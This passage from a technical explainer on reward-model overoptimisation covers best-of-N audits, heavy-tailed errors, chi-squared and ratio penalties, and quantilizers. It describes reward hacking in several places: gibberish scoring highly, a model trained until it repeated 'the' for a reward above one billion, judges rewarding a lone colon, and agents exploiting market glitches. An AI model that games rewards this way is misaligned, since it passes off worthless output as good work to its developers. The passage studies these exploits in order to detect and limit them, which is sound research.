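In one attack on the top-ranked reward model, the score given to gibberish depended heavily on its length. When the gibberish was truncated, its average score stayed below that of GPT-5's answers at every tested length up to 1,792 tokens, then jumped from about 7 to over 30 at 2,048 tokens. A search limited to 133 tokens would have missed this jump. The experiment does not establish a heavy tail, because it does not measure how likely an ordinary base policy is to produce the gibberish.

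Light-tailed scores also do not guarantee light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues note that the error X and the true value V could both be heavy-tailed and cancel out in the score U, though they consider this unusual. It would happen if a reward model gave ordinary scores to disastrous answers. For example, an answer with a true value of −1,000 and a score of 5 has an error of 1,005. Optimising for the score would neither particularly favour that answer nor avoid it.

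If a developer can check whether answers are correct, they can test the error more directly. They can assign all wrong answers the same true value, so that the scores of those answers differ only because of error. Gui and colleagues recommend plotting the logarithm of the share of wrong answers that score above s against s. The curve becomes a straight line if the error has an exponential tail, keeps getting steeper if the tail is thinner, and flattens out if the tail is heavy.

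In experiments on 65 combinations of task and reward model, scores alone were a poor guide to where a limit on N would improve results. The spread of the top scores had an AUC of 0.355, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Tail calibration, which also uses true values, did far better.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Later studies mostly agree that scores of ordinary samples have light upper tails. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined 5,000 scores for each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem. The reward model came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which includes the model that gave gibberish a score of 43.78. The distributions were often skewed overall, but their upper tails closely followed a truncated normal distribution.

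Several studies found that the longer tail was on the low side, so optimising for high scores does not lead towards it. Aouad and colleagues examined 8,192 gold-model scores for each of four prompts and found negative skew in all four. *AdaBoN* (2025) found the same for most prompts with one pairing of language model and reward model. In *BEACON* (2025), scores from a Nemotron reward model were roughly normal, with occasional low outliers. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) modelled the scores for each prompt as a mixture of two normal distributions, and this predicted the highest of 32 or more scores well.

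*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) has the largest set of measurements. It uses six leading reward models to score answers for 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers per pair. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. If scores are Gaussian and both of these hold, best-of-N improves at first and then gets worse as N grows, as in the earlier example with noisier wrong answers. This supports the critics who expected dependence between error and true value to cause more trouble than heavy tails.

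The tail looks different when the inputs are not ordinary samples. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) scored single tokens instead of whole answers. For every reward model it tested, most tokens scored low and a few scored much higher, so the distribution had a long right tail.

Training can also change how heavy the tail is. In their work on tail-aware bounds, Zhang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to exploit a Skywork reward model under a KL penalty. The upper tail of the Skywork scores became heavier than that of a normal distribution, while scores from a second reward model rose and then fell. A tail heavier than normal may still be lighter than exponential, so this doesn't demonstrate catastrophic Goodhart. But it does mean that a test on the base policy may not describe the scores later in training.

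These estimates are easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, demonstrates three ways to get a false result, using a classifier that gives texts a probability of being toxic:

- **Too few samples.** With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a language model's inputs seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009.
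- **Bounded scores.** Toxicity probabilities pile up near 1, and estimates of ξ from 0.9 to 1.2 suggested very heavy tails. After Zhou converted each probability p to ln(p/(1 − p)), the estimates for the top 1% of scores were between −0.18 and 0.
- **A lucky threshold.** Zhou compared language models at five thresholds. A difference in ξ appeared convincing at one of them and disappeared at the others.

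The standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√m, where m is the number of scores above the threshold. The top 5% of Kwa and colleagues' 16,000 Llama texts would give 800 scores and a standard error of about 0.035, which is small enough to distinguish an exponential tail from the Pareto in the table, but not from a power law with ξ = 0.05. Sampling error is a particular concern for methods that estimate the tail separately for each prompt, as *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) does with the Hill estimator. Zhou adds that bounded scores were not a problem in the 2024 measurements, because Starling's scores, unlike probabilities, had no fixed range.

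The 2024 finding therefore still holds for ordinary samples from language models, whose scores have a light tail, but it does not extend to outputs that only an extensive search would find. The Skywork reward models, for example, have light tails on ordinary samples but still give very high scores to gibberish.

### Rewards from real-world outcomes

Kwa and colleagues think future rewards may have heavier tails, for example when an agent trades stocks and receives its profit as the reward. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and profit has no built-in limit like the one in a reward model's network. Other outcomes that grow by repeated multiplication, such as a company's sales or a video's audience, may also be heavy-tailed, because the product of many independent random factors is roughly lognormal. A lognormal distribution is heavy-tailed even when each factor varies only a little.

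A heavy tail in profit is not itself an error if the developer wants profit, but mistakes in measuring profit can be just as extreme. Suppose a simulated market occasionally lists a $100 share at one cent, so that an agent can sell it for 10,000 times what it paid. If this affects one trade in a million, it adds 1 percentage point to the average return per trade, ten times what a legitimate strategy earning 0.1% per trade would add. An agent that learned to look for the glitch would gain far more.

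Kwa and colleagues tested what a heavy-tailed error can do in reinforcement learning. They treated a reward model's score as the true value and trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on that score plus a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted β during training to aim for a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model's texts were still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later texts repeated "the" a huge number of times, and the training reward passed one billion. Kwa and colleagues caution that the result depends on the training settings.

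The measurements from 2025 and 2026 do not cover agents rewarded for real-world outcomes, so the argument that their rewards have heavier tails rests mainly on how those outcomes are distributed. That argument does not apply to every agent. A coding agent that earns 1 when its program passes the tests and 0 otherwise cannot receive an extreme reward, nor can a system that a language model marks out of ten. Both can still receive top marks they don't deserve. Zhang and colleagues' paper on the gibberish experiments cites studies in which adding the word "Solution" or a single colon was enough to earn high marks from language models acting as judges. A tail test would not detect this, because the marks are within the normal range.

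## Auditing the top-ranked outputs and setting a sampling budget

A developer who can find out which answers are good can measure the true value of the outputs that the reward model ranks highest. This is a more direct test than looking at the shape of the score distribution. It catches a judge that gives full marks to wrong answers, even though none of its scores is extreme. It also helps the developer set N, the number of outputs sampled per prompt in best-of-N.

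### What accuracy on pairs predicts

Most tests of reward models measure accuracy on pairs, which is how often the better of two answers gets the higher score. Suppose a reward model gets 80% of pairs right, and a fault then makes every output in its top 0.1% worthless. A random pair includes one of those outputs about 0.2% of the time, so accuracy changes by at most 0.2 percentage points. A test would need about 160,000 pairs for a change that small to be twice its standard error.

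Best-of-N is much more exposed to the fault. It picks its winner from the top 0.1% of outputs 1.6% of the time at N = 16, 6% at N = 64 and 63% at N = 1,000. If those outputs would otherwise have been correct 90% of the time, the fault lowers accuracy by 1.4 points at N = 16 and 57 points at N = 1,000.

Accuracy on pairs is still useful for choosing between reward models. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher benchmark scores produced larger best-of-N gains in code and mathematics. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), average benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with average best-of-N performance on other tasks. Scores on the factuality questions were the best predictor, and scores on the mathematics questions were a good predictor of both mathematics and coding results. For reinforcement learning, the benchmark was only a rough guide because results levelled off once the reward model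 was reasonably good.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained language models against different reward models and had people on a crowdsourcing platform judge the results. They tested 12 measures of reward-model quality against these judgments, which reflect what developers ultimately care about. They consider training a model and having people judge it the best test available, but too expensive for routine use.

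*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports less encouraging figures for reward models meant to match individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with their ranking under best-of-N and 0.37 with their ranking under PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. A Spearman correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Two other benchmarks had correlations of at most 0.14. A measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking was much higher, at 0.92 and 0.93, so the benchmark may be better at finding the best few reward models than at ordering the rest.

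These studies all help a developer choose a reward model, but they don't show at what N a given reward model starts to do harm.

### True value at each score rank

Let Q(u) be the average true value of the outputs at score quantile u, so that Q(0.99) is the average at the edge of the top 1%. The quantile of the best-of-N winner has density N · u^(N−1), so

A(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to study best-of-N, and Gui and colleagues turned it into an audit. The formula uses only ranks and requires no assumption about how error relates to true value.

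Gui and colleagues also work out what one more draw is worth:

A(N+1) − A(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N · (1 − u) · Q′(u) du

Here Q′ is the slope of Q. A new output changes the result only if it beats the current winner. It moves the result past quantile u if all N earlier outputs rank below u, which has probability u^N, and the new one ranks above u, which has probability 1 − u. The slope Q′(u) gives the gain or loss from passing u.

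The weight u^N · (1 − u) is never negative, so A(N) can fall only if Q falls somewhere. The weight is largest at u = N/(N + 1), which is the 94th percentile at N = 16, the 98.5th at N = 64 and the 99.9th at N = 1,000. If A(N) starts to fall around N = 64, true value probably falls within roughly the top 1.5% of scores.

If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, A(N) has at most one peak, because each extra draw shifts weight towards the falling part of Q. A developer can therefore stop at the first N where another draw doesn't increase A(N).

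In Theorem 1, Khalaf and colleagues go further and state that A(N) has at most one turning point whenever true value is bounded and non-negative, but this is too strong. Suppose that all answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles and above the 99th are right, and the rest are wrong. The chance that the winner is right rises to 63% at N = 3, falls to 29% at N = 25 and then climbs towards 100%. Gui and colleagues state only that A(N) cannot have more turning points than Q, which is consistent with this example. Several turning points could also arise in practice, for example if easy prompts peak at a small N and hard prompts at a large one. Computing the whole curve is therefore safer than stopping at the first fall.

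### Estimating the curve and choosing a cap

To estimate A(N), a developer draws K outputs for each prompt, sorts them by score and averages true value across prompts at each rank, from r₁ for the lowest score to r_K for the highest. Best-of-N returns the output at rank j if it draws that output and takes its other N − 1 draws from the j − 1 outputs below. Hence

A(N) = Σ r_j · C(j−1, N−1) / C(K, N)

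where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the sum runs from j = N to K. Outputs with tied scores share the average of their true values. One set of outputs gives an estimate for every N up to K.

Suppose K is 4 and the average true values, from the lowest score to the highest, are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4. Then A(1) is 0.50, A(2) is 0.58, A(3) is 0.53 and A(4) is 0.40, so the best budget is 2.

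Gui and colleagues summarise the top of the curve with a statistic they call tail excess:

T(τ) = (1/(1 − τ)) · ∫_τ^1 (Q(u) − E[V]) du

This is the average true value of the outputs above quantile τ minus the average for all outputs. In the example it is +0.15 for the top half and −0.10 for the top quarter. A negative value means the top-ranked outputs are worse on average than randomly chosen ones.

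A positive tail excess is less conclusive. If outputs are worth 0.5 on average, 0.9 at the 90th percentile and 0.7 in the top 1%, the tail excess of the top 1% is +0.2, but best-of-N still loses true value once N is large enough to pick mostly from that top 1%.

Choosing the best N and measuring its benefit on the same data would exaggerate the benefit, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. Gui and colleagues therefore split the prompts in half. For sets of 32 outputs per prompt, their procedure is:

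1. On one half, calculate the tail excess of the top four outputs.
2. If it is negative, cap N at whichever of 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 32 gives the highest A(N). Otherwise keep N at 32.
3. On the other half, measure how much the cap improves on N = 32.
4. Swap the halves and repeat.

### Simulated reward models

Gui and colleagues first tested their theory in 162 simulated settings. The settings combined three distributions of true value, six correlations between score and true value (from 0.5 to 0.95) and nine kinds of error. For each setting, they drew 20,000 sets of 512 outputs.

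In the 54 main settings, true value had a uniform distribution with standard deviation 1. A(N) clearly fell in 24 of them, all of which had Student-t error with six or fewer degrees of freedom. It never clearly fell with Gaussian or Laplace error, as the analysis of error tails predicts. A higher correlation between score and true value delayed the fall and made it smaller. With 2.5 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.5, A(N) peaked at N = 12 and had dropped about 0.5 by N = 512. With a correlation of 0.95, it peaked at N = 32 and dropped about 0.3.

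Most of these settings satisfy the theory's assumptions, so they mainly confirm that the mathematics is right. The earlier simulations, in which Gaussian error was larger for worse outputs, are better evidence that accuracy on pairs is a weak guide to best-of-N performance. One simulated reward model had 83% accuracy on pairs, higher than any real reward model in Gui and colleagues' mathematics tests, but its best-of-N performance still fell by 0.6 standard deviations of true value after N = 32.

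### A reward model that saw only the answers

In a test with real reward models, Gui and colleagues had the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems from MATH-500 and 1,319 easier school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Four reward models scored every answer twice, once with the question and once without it. Because the answers stayed the same, any difference in A(N) had to come from the scoring.

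Only one reward model, Tulu-3 8B, showed a fall in accuracy larger than sampling noise could explain, and only when it was not given the questions. On MATH-500, its accuracy without the questions peaked at N = 4 and had fallen 6.0 points by N = 256 (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.8 points). Its top 1% of answers were correct 3.1 points less often than average without the question, compared with 5.4 points more often with it.

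Two further tests suggest that the missing question did not cause the fall. When Gui and colleagues put a placeholder where the question had been, the fall shrank to 0.8 points, which could be noise, and the top 1% were again better than average. When they paired each answer with the wrong question, accuracy on pairs dropped from 74% to 61%, but there was still no clear fall in A(N). The original answer-only format had also presented the answer as the user's message instead of the assistant's reply. A developer whose audit gives a bad result should therefore check that the reward model receives text in the layout it was trained on.

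This failure, too, extended beyond extreme scores. The exact curve peaked at N = 3, which suggests that true value began to fall around the 75th percentile. Accuracy on pairs was only 58%, so an ordinary test would also have given some warning. The top-ranked answers were shorter than the others, so a simple preference for length does not explain the result. They were also less likely to contain a clearly marked final answer.

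### Sixty-five pairs of task and reward model

The widest test used public data from Frick and colleagues, with 32 answers per prompt from four language models. The tasks were competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro), instruction following (IFEval) and Python programming (MBPP+). Testing 13 reward models on each of the five tasks gave 65 pairs of task and reward model.

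In 59 of the 65 pairs, the top eighth of answers were at least as good as average. All six exceptions were in Python programming. The table gives tail excess and losses in percentage points of correct answers.

| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs | Tail excess, top eighth | Best N | Loss from best N to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
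| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron 340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling 7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

For four of the six reward models, the best choice was not to use the model. Those four also ranked pairs of programs less accurately than chance. Their faults were therefore not limited to the top-ranked outputs, and a standard accuracy test would have revealed them.

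The comparison of the two methods supports this. Splitting each pair's data in half gave 130 chances to choose a cap and test it. The cap clearly improved results in nine of them, eight in programming and one in science. Tail excess predicted these cases with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.972 for accuracy on pairs. With so few successes, the difference could easily be chance. Gui and colleagues accept that their audit does not replace accuracy on pairs. Its advantage is that it shows which values of N are at risk.

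Compared with always using N = 32, the caps raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 points over all 65 pairs and 9.2 points in the six programming cases. A softer selection rule, which sometimes picks an output other than the top-ranked one, raised it by 0.68 points overall and 9.2 points in the programming cases. Gui and colleagues also audited a scoring rule that simply rewards length. Its tail excess was negative on all five tasks, so the audit detected this deliberately bad scorer.

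The highest-scoring wrong programs looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and were more likely to parse as valid Python and to include documentation. They were less likely to include examples or checks of their own output. These are correlations, but they are consistent with a reward model that judges programs partly by appearance.

The results also depended on which language model wrote the programs. The eighth of programs that Eurus scored highest was 13.0 points better than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but 12.7 points worse when Claude 3 Haiku did. A cap chosen for one language model may be wrong for another, so a developer should repeat the audit after changing the language model. All four language models in this test date from 2024, and failures may not be as rare with current models.

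### HedgeTune and Best-of-Poisson

Instead of comparing a list of budgets, Khalaf and colleagues find the point where the curve stops rising. If N can take any positive value, the slope of A(N) is

∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + N · ln u) · u^(N−1) du

The HedgeTune algorithm converts a calibration set of scores into ranks, finds the N that makes this slope zero, and rounds it to a whole number. Calibration needs true values, but a developer has to do it only once per setup.

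Khalaf and colleagues illustrate the method with a true value proportional to u¹² · (1 − u), scaled so that its maximum is 1. The best outputs are at the 92nd percentile, and those at the very top are worthless. A(N) is proportional to N / ((N + 12)(N + 13)). It rises from 0.19 at N = 1 to 0.68 at N = 12 and 13, then falls to 0.27 at N = 100 and 0.03 at N = 1,000. HedgeTune finds the peak at N = 12.5, where the slope is zero. On other curves, a zero slope may also mark a low point or the lower of two peaks, so a developer should still look at the whole curve.

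When the best N is small, whole numbers give only coarse control. Best-of-Poisson avoids this by making the budget random. It draws a number n from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, samples n + 1 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. The average budget is μ + 1, and μ can take any positive value. Averaging the best-of-N density over the random budget gives the density of the winner's quantile:

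p(u) = (μu + 1) · e^(μ(u − 1))

Best-of-Poisson is very close to the optimal policy under a KL penalty when the reward is the rank u. If the two policies have the same average rank, their KL divergences from the base policy differ by at most 0.007 nats. Khalaf and colleagues therefore describe Best-of-Poisson as a way to approximate reinforcement learning from human feedback without training a new model for each penalty.

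That description holds only if training also rewards ranks. If training rewards raw scores, one huge score can dominate the optimal policy. Best-of-Poisson cannot reproduce this because no rank exceeds 1. This limit makes its own outputs safer, but it also makes the method a poor guide to what a penalised policy would do with extreme raw scores.

In the first of their two main experiments, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and reversed the order of the scores among the top 5% to 20%. True value rose and then fell under both best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson, and HedgeTune located the peaks. Even when only the top 5% were affected, a tuned softer rule did about 10% better than best-of-N from around N = 50. However, the fault was artificial and the experiment used only one prompt.

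In their second, more realistic experiment, Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons and used a larger reward model as the source of true value. Each small model scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Overoptimisation was easier to see when there were fewer comparisons or when a quarter of the labels were wrong, and tuning N or μ avoided it. With some reward models, true value fell from the start, so the best budget was a single draw. With others, true value fell or stayed flat at first and rose only at larger N, which Khalaf and colleagues call "reward grokking". A developer who stopped increasing N when true value first fell would miss the later rise.

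In their conference presentation, Khalaf and colleagues report that tuning also reduced reward hacking on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, with reward models of up to 8 billion parameters. Gui and colleagues found no negative tail excess on either task. Both findings may hold, because performance can fall from its peak while the reward model's top-ranked answers are still better than average.

### Budgets larger than the pool

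Gui and colleagues advise developers never to extrapolate a rising curve beyond the size of the sample pool, because the pool can't show that a larger budget is safe. Suppose every output in the top 1 in 100,000 is wrong. This lowers best-of-32 accuracy by at most 0.03 percentage points, too little to detect in any realistic test, but it can lower best-of-100,000 accuracy by 63 points.

A developer can test a large sampling budget without judging every output, which helps because judging outputs usually costs much more than generating and scoring them. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 outputs for each of 500 prompts. Judging only the top-ranked output for each prompt estimates A(1,000), and judging one random output per prompt estimates A(1). This takes 1,000 judgements instead of 500,000. If answers are simply right or wrong, the estimated difference should have a standard error of at most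 about 3 percentage points. Also judging the top-ranked output among the first 10 and the first 100 for each prompt would add A(10) and A(100) to the curve.

The audit's accuracy also depends on how well it measures true value. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer. For other tasks, Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language model as a judge, or a stronger reward model that takes too much compute for everyday use. The audit then shows only where the two scorers disagree, so an answer that both overrate will look like a success.

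The audit applies only to the policy that produced the pool, so a developer using reinforcement learning would have to repeat the audit on fresh samples during training. Even a good result would not show that the KL penalty was strong enough, because the audit does not account for the size of the scores.

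## Choosing a penalty that holds in the tail

Some penalties restrain rare exploits better than the KL penalty does, but they also block more legitimate improvement, so a developer should choose one no stronger than the reward model's errors require. That choice depends on the tail of the error, because each penalty's bound on how much error a policy can pick up requires a different average of the error to be finite.

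### What each penalty assumes about the error

Let w(y) = π(y)/π₀(y) be the factor by which training has multiplied an output's probability. The KL divergence is the new policy's average of log w. The chi-squared divergence is the base policy's average of the squared distance between w and 1:

χ² = E_π₀[(w − 1)²]

A ratio limit is simpler still. It requires w(y) ≤ k for every output y.

For the KL divergence, the formula for the best penalised objective also holds with the error X in place of the score:

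E_π[X] ≤ β · KL + β · log E_π₀[e^(X/β)]

This says nothing unless the average of e^(X/β) is finite, which rules out every heavy upper tail.

The chi-squared bound comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, under which the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. Since w averages 1 under the base policy, subtracting a constant from X changes nothing in the first step:

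E_π[X] − E_π₀[X] = E_π₀[(w − 1)(X − E_π₀[X])] ≤ √χ² · σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the error under the base policy, so the bound only requires the error to have finite variance. Tang and colleagues' bound for reward shift works the same way, and their factor C is √(1 + χ²).

Under a ratio limit, no output can count more than k times as much as before:

E_π[X] ≤ E_π₀[w · |X|] ≤ k · E_π₀[|X|]

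The average size of the error has to be finite, and nothing else does.

The c/t construction for the Pareto tail t⁻³ at t = 1,000 gave a policy that produces a group of outputs 1% of the time, while the base policy produces them once in a billion samples. The table compares this policy with best-of-64.

| Measure | What must be finite | Exploiting policy | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | average of e^(X/β) | 0.15 | 3.2 |
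| Chi-squared divergence | variance of X | 100,000 | 31 |
| Largest ratio w | average of \|X\| | 10 million | 64 |

The exploiting policy's KL divergence is about one-twentieth that of best-of-64, but its chi-squared divergence is about 3,000 times as large and its largest probability ratio about 150,000 times as large.

The undeserved score advantage that a region with base probability q needs to take half of the policy's outputs rises from about β · ln(1/q) under a KL penalty to about β/q under a penalty of β · χ². At β = 1, a one-in-a-million region needs a million points instead of 13.8. (The two values of β are not quite equivalent, because χ² is about twice the KL divergence for small changes, but that accounts for only a factor of two.) A million is also the payoff that would persuade Pascal at the same odds, so under a chi-squared penalty an exploit no longer needs a much smaller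 score than the payoff a mugger would have to promise. Under a ratio limit, the region's share never exceeds k · q, whatever its score.

### When chi-squared fails too

Suppose the score exceeds t with probability t^(−1.5) for large t, so its mean is finite but its variance is infinite. The c/t construction with c = 10 can then make the chi-squared penalty arbitrarily small, as it did the KL penalty for lighter tails. The average score still rises by about 30 points in every row below.

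| Threshold t | Base chance of exceeding t | New chance | χ² | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻³ | 10% | 9.8 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.001% | 0.10 | 10,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.00001% | 0.010 | 100,000 |

The chi-squared divergence goes to zero while the largest ratio grows without limit. A ratio limit of 100 would therefore allow only the first row of the sequence. Under that limit, the highest average score any policy could reach is about 65, starting from 3.

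A language model has finitely many outputs, so its errors always have a finite variance, but that variance may be much larger than an estimate from samples. Suppose one output in a billion has an error of a million points. It adds only 0.001 to the average size of the error but 1,000 to the variance. A policy with a chi-squared divergence of just 1 could gain about 32 points of error from it. A developer who estimated the variance from a million samples would have a 99.9% chance of never seeing that output.

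Hsu and colleagues give a general form of the bound that covers the penalties in between. Penalising the average of w^a under the base policy requires the error X to have a finite average of |X|^(a/(a−1)). Setting a = 2 gives the chi-squared case. With a = 1.5 the error needs a finite third moment, and with a = 4 it needs only a finite moment of order 4/3, which an error with tail t^(−1.5) has.

Stronger penalties restrict good policies as well as bad ones. For any policy with a largest ratio of k,

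KL ≤ log(1 + χ²) ≤ log k

Limiting the probability ratio to 1,000 keeps the KL divergence below 6.9 nats. A policy with a KL divergence of 50 nats from the base policy has a chi-squared divergence of at least 5 × 10²¹. A developer whose training normally goes that far cannot expect the same improvement under a strict chi-squared limit. If the base policy solves a problem once in ten million attempts, a ratio limit of 100 allows the new policy to solve it no more than once in 100,000.

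### Quantilizers

The best policy under a ratio limit has a name. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called it a quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market that has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A maximiser would take the most profitable plan it could find. A quantilizer with parameter q does the following:

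1. Rank the outputs by score.
2. Keep the top share q, measured by probability under the base policy.
3. Draw one output from the base policy, restricted to that share.

A quantilizer with q = 1 is the same as the base policy, and as q approaches zero, it approaches always choosing the highest-scoring output that the base policy can produce. It makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. If the base policy would cause a crash once in a million plans, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause one at most once in 10,000, even if plans that crash received extremely high scores.

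Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee. If the score never underrates an output, so that X is never negative, then

E_q[V] ≥ E_q[U] − E_π₀[X]/q

where E_q is the average under the quantilizer. Taylor also proved that no other policy has a better guarantee of this kind. For any policy that multiplies some output's probability by 1/q, there is a pattern of errors, with the same average under the base policy, that leaves it no better off than the quantilizer's guarantee. If a policy produces something that the base policy never does, its loss has no limit at all.

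Suppose scores are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and overrate outputs by 0.1 on average. The guarantee then gives the following worst cases.

| q | Rise in average score | Guaranteed change in average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | +0.70 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | +1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | +0.85 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | −7.2 |

The guarantee is best when q is about 0.18, which is very mild optimisation. A developer who wants a gain of more than one point has to rely on the errors being less harmful than in the worst case.

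The guarantee also depends on the direction of the errors. If the score can underrate outputs by up to c points, the worst case falls by a further c · (1/q − 1). Carey shows that if underrating has no limit but overrating does, either plain optimisation or plain imitation of the base policy has the better guarantee. When neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee. This is because large errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so a small average error no longer means the individual errors are small.

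*When to use quantilization*, a post on the LessWrong forum, offers a reason to expect a small average error under the base policy when people demonstrate the task. A teacher may forget to penalise some failures, but should remember to penalise the mistakes they often make themselves. This argument is plausible for common mistakes, but less so for a learned reward model, where an error too rare to appear in any sample can still dominate the average.

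A quantilizer gains nothing if most of the outputs in its top share are bad. The audit of top-ranked outputs directly measures the quantilizer's gain in average true value, because that gain equals the tail excess above quantile 1 − q. With the Starling reward model, for example, a quantilizer with q = 1/8 would have chosen correct programs 15.7 percentage points less often than random selection.

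Best-of-N is close to a quantilizer. An output cannot win more often than it appears among the N draws, so its probability rises by a factor of at most N. With Gaussian scores, the best of 64 averages 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, against 2.51 for a quantilizer with q = 1/64. The quantilizer averages higher because it raises the probability of every output in the top 1/64 by the full factor of 64.

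Applying a quantilizer repeatedly weakens its limit on how much more likely harmful behavior can become. A commenter in *Explained simply quantilizers*, another LessWrong discussion, warns that when a system quantilizes each episode separately, such as each day of trading, correlations between episodes can compound into something worse. An agent that quantilizes each of 20 steps with q = 0.5 can make a harmful sequence of steps about a million times more likely. Ranking and sampling whole sequences is safer, though a long task may leave few complete sequences to choose from.

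Reinforcement learning has no equally simple way to enforce a ratio limit. PPO clips the ratio between the updated policy and the one that produced the latest samples, not the base policy, so the total ratio can still grow over many updates. Carey instead trained networks to imitate only the highest-scoring demonstrations. He tested this in three modified control and video-game tasks. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but was rewarded for how far right it was. In another, a hopping robot was rewarded for how far it leaned forward. In the third, a pinball game, trapping the ball between two bumpers raised the score but did not count as good play.

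Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the reward in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed it on the true objective. Compared with simple imitation of all the demonstrations, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better in the hopping task, but quantilizers were somewhat worse in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball task, because the score there could never underrate a game. One possible reason quantilizers still did worse there is that a network trained on a few top demonstrations only approximates the quantilizer, and the guarantee does not cover the network's mistakes.

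### Chi-squared penalties in language-model training

A chi-squared penalty is easier to add to training than a hard limit because it is smooth. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) builds one into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores an answer as β · log w, which the new method, χPO, replaces with β · (w + log w).

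The extra w term makes it much harder to increase the probability of a rare answer. If scores span a range R, the optimal policy under the KL penalty can multiply an answer's probability by up to about e^(R/β). Under the combined penalty, the factor is at most a constant times 1 + R/β. For R = 10 and β = 1, these expressions come to about 22,000 and 11. Huang and colleagues keep the KL term because a pure chi-squared penalty can set an answer's probability to exactly zero, in which case the formula that lets DPO do without a reward model no longer holds.

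The paper illustrates the difference with a prompt that has a safe answer worth 0.5, a rare good answer worth 1, and a rare bad answer worth 0. All other answers are also worth 0. The base policy gives the safe answer with probability 50% and each rare answer with probability 0.05%. Neither rare answer appears in the training data, and the learned reward swaps their scores, giving the bad answer 1 and the good answer 0. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy under the KL penalty returns the bad answer 96% of the time, and average true value falls from 0.25 under the base policy to 0.02. The combined penalty limits the bad answer to 0.5% and raises average true value to 0.497.

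The KL penalty can also do well here with better tuning. Its best result is about 0.47, at a β near 0.145. The combined penalty is much less sensitive to β and still reaches 0.476 when β is only 0.005.

The same pattern appears in training. Huang and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged its summaries against a baseline. The table gives average win rates over three runs.

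| β | Passes over the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

At the standard setting of β = 0.05 and one training pass, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO's advantage is that a bad choice of β or too much training does far less damage. Part of this advantage may come from a stronger penalty, because χPO adds a second penalty to the one in DPO, and its policy stayed closer to the base policy at the same β. Comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence would show how much of the advantage comes from penalty strength.

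Huang and colleagues also prove that χPO can compete with any policy that the training data covers well. The guarantee contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the range of the true scores, and this factor is about 500 million when R is 10. The theorem supports the choice of divergence, but the factor is too large for a developer to use the guarantee to estimate the remaining error.

### A bound that allows error to depend on quality

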